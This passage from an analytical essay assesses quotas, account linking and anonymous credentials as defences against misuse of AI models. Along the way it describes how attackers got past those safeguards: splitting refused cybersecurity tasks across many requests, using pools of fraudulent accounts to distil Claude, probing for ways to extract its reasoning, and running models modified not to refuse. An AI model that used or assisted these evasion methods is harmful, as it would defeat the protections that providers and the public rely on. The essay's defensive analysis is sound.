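Part of this increase comes from how the formula counts refused customers. If the service counts each one only once, however often they retry, R drops out of the formula. In the first column, a service willing to turn away 1% of such customers permanently could still stop every attack. But it would have to keep refusing through every rewording and every new account, while the attacker learned from each decision. In a simulation, an attacker who could see only whether each request was allowed or blocked learned to succeed 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach. The service can't learn from its blocks in the same way, because it doesn't find out whether it stopped an attacker or a customer.

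Sun and colleagues then tested actual monitoring software. They built 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that commercial models refuse to do as a whole, and split them into 365 parts. They also generated 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts and added many ordinary, unrelated messages. They compared ten policies, including doing nothing. Among the policies that blocked at most 1% of the legitimate requests for the parts and at most 0.5% of the unrelated messages, the best still let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt.

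Understanding the requests better would not have solved the problem. One policy was given an exact list of the parts that each request supplied. When it kept a single tally of those parts for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the legitimate requests. With a separate tally for each group of linked accounts, it never stopped attackers who used new accounts. A hypothetical policy that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked no one else.

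The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that attackers can easily retry and can keep getting accounts that the service cannot connect. It also assumes that legitimate users want the same parts as attackers and word their requests similarly. Finally, it assumes that the service has only the requests and ordinary account data, with no independent evidence about who is asking or what they do with the answers.

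The legitimate requests were also synthetic, so the experiment does not show how often real customers ask for such parts, and the results depend heavily on that frequency. On a further set of tasks, with one legitimate request for each attack request, the best policy within the limits let 40% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and 84% within five. With between 11 and 12 legitimate requests for each attack request, every policy within the limits let at least 99% succeed at the first attempt. A service could therefore be much better at stopping attacks when the requested part is rare and specialized than when thousands of programmers want it.

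Sun and colleagues suggest using evidence from outside the request record, such as payment, reputation, privacy-preserving credentials or reliable links between accounts. A service can also limit what people do with the answers, for example by running code only in a sealed environment. They note that such measures restrict access and that attackers will try to evade them.

### Baidu's 30 accounts

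People who use many accounts often leave more traces than the theory assumes. An early case is the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which computer systems recognized objects in photographs. Teams sent their results to a server that scored them on a test set, and each team could submit at most twice a week. This cap limited selection, since a team that can score many slightly different systems can keep the one that happens to do best on the test.

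In June 2015, the organizers reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that period (ImageNet, 2015).

Suppose the systems were all equally good and their scores varied only by luck, along a bell curve. The best of 200 would score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.2 for the best of 48. Making four times as many submissions would therefore raise the best score by only about half a standard deviation, which fits the organizers' description of a "small but potentially significant advantage". The organizers were also concerned that the team could have used the test results to decide which methods to develop next, an advantage this calculation doesn't include.

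The organizers probably caught the team because it submitted so often. It made more than 40 submissions in five days in March 2015, and the organizers published a chart of its activity next to one for all other accounts. They noticed the irregularities on May 14 and contacted the team three days later. But the first public notice from ImageNet (2015) says that someone had brought the matter to the organizers' attention, so they may have had a tip. Neither notice explains how they connected the 30 accounts.

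The organizers asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told Enterprise Technology (2015) that the team had not broken any rules. In a letter to staff that was reposted on a forum, Baidu (2015) mentioned that some junior engineers had heard rumours of other organizations with several accounts. If the rumours were true, the organizers missed some teams that were less conspicuous than Baidu's.

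### Campaigns against Claude

The largest documented cases involve *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it without permission and does not sell access in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. With a lifetime quota of 100 exchanges per account, collecting that many would have taken over 160,000 accounts.

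A different clue gave away each campaign:

- DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in step with one another, in identical patterns, and shared payment methods. Data attached to the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers.
- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to see as a single operation. Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
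- Anthropic connected MiniMax's accounts through request data and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. The campaign was still running at the time. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services, which helped Anthropic confirm who they were.

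Later campaigns show how little each account may need to do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Dividing its totals gives rough daily averages for three of them:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
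| Moonshot, over 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A quota of 1,000 calls a day would not have stopped the average account in any of these campaigns. A quota of 25 calls a day, which keeps the daily risk at 1% in the earlier example, would have affected the average account only in Alibaba's campaign. Some accounts were no doubt much busier than the average, but an organizer who knows the limit can spread the calls more evenly across accounts.

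Closing accounts one at a time did not end the campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind suspicious activity so it can act against all of that organization's accounts together.

Distillers also make repeated attempts. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before it answers. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic has responded by tightening usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Since September 24, 2026, it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. At that rate,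 an honest customer making 1,000 calls a day would pay for up to one wrongly blocked request a day.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure is for the model's reasoning. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of starting an attack. But it had also made the reasoning much harder to extract from any account, so the figure does not isolate the effect of linking accounts.

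These campaigns were easier to detect than a search for one harmful output would be, because a distiller needs a vast number of answers and Anthropic looks for high volume and repetitive prompts. In our example, a 63% chance of success takes 10,000 draws. Someone with 100 accounts could make them with less than a thousandth of the traffic that Anthropic described in February. The published cases also include only the campaigns that Anthropic found.

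### When an account is not a person

One account can also serve several actors. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same resellers. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed requests to Claude from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. A quota on the accounts would have counted their requests together with Moonshot's own.

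Some actors get model outputs without making any calls. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of such records can search thousands of outputs and keep the most useful ones without adding to any count of samples drawn. Linking accounts would not reveal the buyer, because the people who made the calls may be ordinary users who don't know their conversations had been sold.

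### Evidence that could connect accounts

Anthropic mostly used information it already had, such as payment details, timing and network addresses. Honest customers don't have to do anything extra, but the service has to store and compare everyone's information to find the few people who run many accounts. The evidence is also easy to misread, since two colleagues may share a payment card and an attacker can buy a different card for every account.

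Identity checks make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. Anthropic can require them for accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people from handing over documents, but some other signal must first flag those accounts. People who are checked can no longer ask anonymously about an illness or a legal problem, and a leak could expose their documents.

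Criminals can also steal or rent identities. Resellers use false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a customer's account. Someone who uses a stolen key also benefits from the victim's good record. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, describes a market in accounts and resold access. It reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom the company later found to have broken its rules. That figure covers every kind of violation, but it shows how much business a provider can do with an account before deciding that something is wrong with it. Providers can also flag legitimate customers by mistake. In one case 袁 describes, Anthropic closed an account after more than a year because its system had wrongly concluded that the user was under 18.

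*Proof of personhood* requires less information. A person shows that they are a real human who has not already registered, without telling the service who they are. Someone still has to check for repeat registrations, usually with an identity document or a scan of the face or eyes. This moves the privacy risk from the AI company to whoever does the check. People who lack documents or are unwilling to be scanned could lose access.

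A *rate-limited anonymous credential* goes further and lets a service enforce a quota without knowing which calls belong to the same person. It could work like this:

1. An issuer checks that someone is a real person without a credential, then certifies a secret number that stays on that person's device.
2. For each draw, the device combines the secret number with the current month and a counter to make a one-time code. It also sends a mathematical proof that the secret is certified and that the counter is between 1 and 100.
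3. The service stores the code. Codes made with different counters look unrelated, even if they come from the same person. If someone uses the same counter twice in a month, the device produces the same code again and the service refuses it.

After 100 draws, the person has no valid codes left until the next month. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because all the codes depend on one secret. The service enforces the quota without keeping a history of anyone's questions.

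If the service can't tell which calls came from the same person, it loses the stateful monitoring that might catch a task split across calls. It also can't give each purpose its own quota, and 100 draws a month is too few for everything a person does. The service could compromise by asking for codes only when a request concerns a dangerous subject, but it would then have to recognize those requests.

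People could also sell their codes. If a month's codes cost $20, the 100 credentials needed on average to find one harmful output would cost about $2,000, compared with $100 for 100 accounts at $1 each. Buying from 100 people is also riskier than filling in a form 100 times. Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies, but did not test them.

### Several providers

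Someone who reaches the limit at one company can continue at another. With quotas N₁, N₂ and so on, and a base rate at each provider, the ceiling on the chance of a harmful output is the sum

N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …

so the weakest safeguards can dominate the total. Suppose five providers each allow 100 draws. At four of them, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and together they give an attacker a 4% chance of success. At the fifth, the rate is 1 in 100, and that provider alone gives a 63% chance. Stricter quotas at the first four would hardly matter.

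Distillers already choose among providers in this way. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. According to Just Security, three leading US developers reported large-scale extraction in February 2026, including OpenAI, which told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

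Providers can warn one another. Anthropic shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This can help another company find an attacker's accounts, but it doesn't count the total samples a customer has drawn across companies. To enforce a common quota, the companies would need to recognize the same customer on each service, and a shared list of customers would reveal who uses which service. A wrongful ban at one company could also become a ban at all of them.

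Anonymous credentials could reduce this problem. If all providers accepted the same monthly codes and shared a list of used ones, a person would have 100 draws in total instead of 100 at each company. The list would contain no names or prompts. But every provider would have to take part, including those that gain customers when competitors become stricter. According to 许, Anthropic has said that rejecting distillers cost it meaningful revenue.

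### Models that nobody meters

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own or rented computers, where no deployer counts the draws. Users can also raise the base rate by modifying the model so that it stops refusing. For their simulated attacker, Sun and colleagues used a version of the open model Qwen3.5 modified not to refuse. They chose tasks that this model could not complete alone, so the attacker still needed help from a stronger, metered service. For tasks that an open model can do, limits on other companies' services offer little protection.

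In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives a reason why open weights might become somewhat less important. AI systems often do better on hard problems if they use more computing power for each answer. If models stop improving much beyond GPT-5's level, and further progress comes from using 100 times as much computing power per answer, free weights would save users relatively little because most of the cost would be in running the model. The argument is weaker if training keeps producing much better models, because more of the ability then comes with the weights.

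A higher price per answer affects a business much more than an attacker who needs far fewer answers. Suppose a hosting company charges $1 per million tokens for an open model, and a reply takes 2,000 tokens. A business that needs a million replies a day pays $2,000 a day. If each reply takes 100 times as much computing, the bill rises to $200,000 a day, which could well deter the business. An attacker who makes 10,000 draws to find one harmful output would pay $20 before the increase and $2,000 after it. It would take another 100-fold increase to reach $200,000, the most that Anthropic's standard tiers let a customer spend in a month. At $10 per million tokens, all these bills would be ten times higher, but a well-funded group could still afford the attacker's $20,000.

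Ord makes the same exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. Using more computing power may even increase the danger from these people, because it lets more models reach the level they need. Ord also notes that extra computing helps most on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, where outside selectors also do best.

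Companies that rent out computing power could in principle track who runs large searches on open models. Ord expects know-your-customer rules of this kind to become less effective, because running a model does not require one huge data centre, so many more suppliers can provide the computing. An attacker could divide a search among several suppliers, as distillers divide their requests among accounts.
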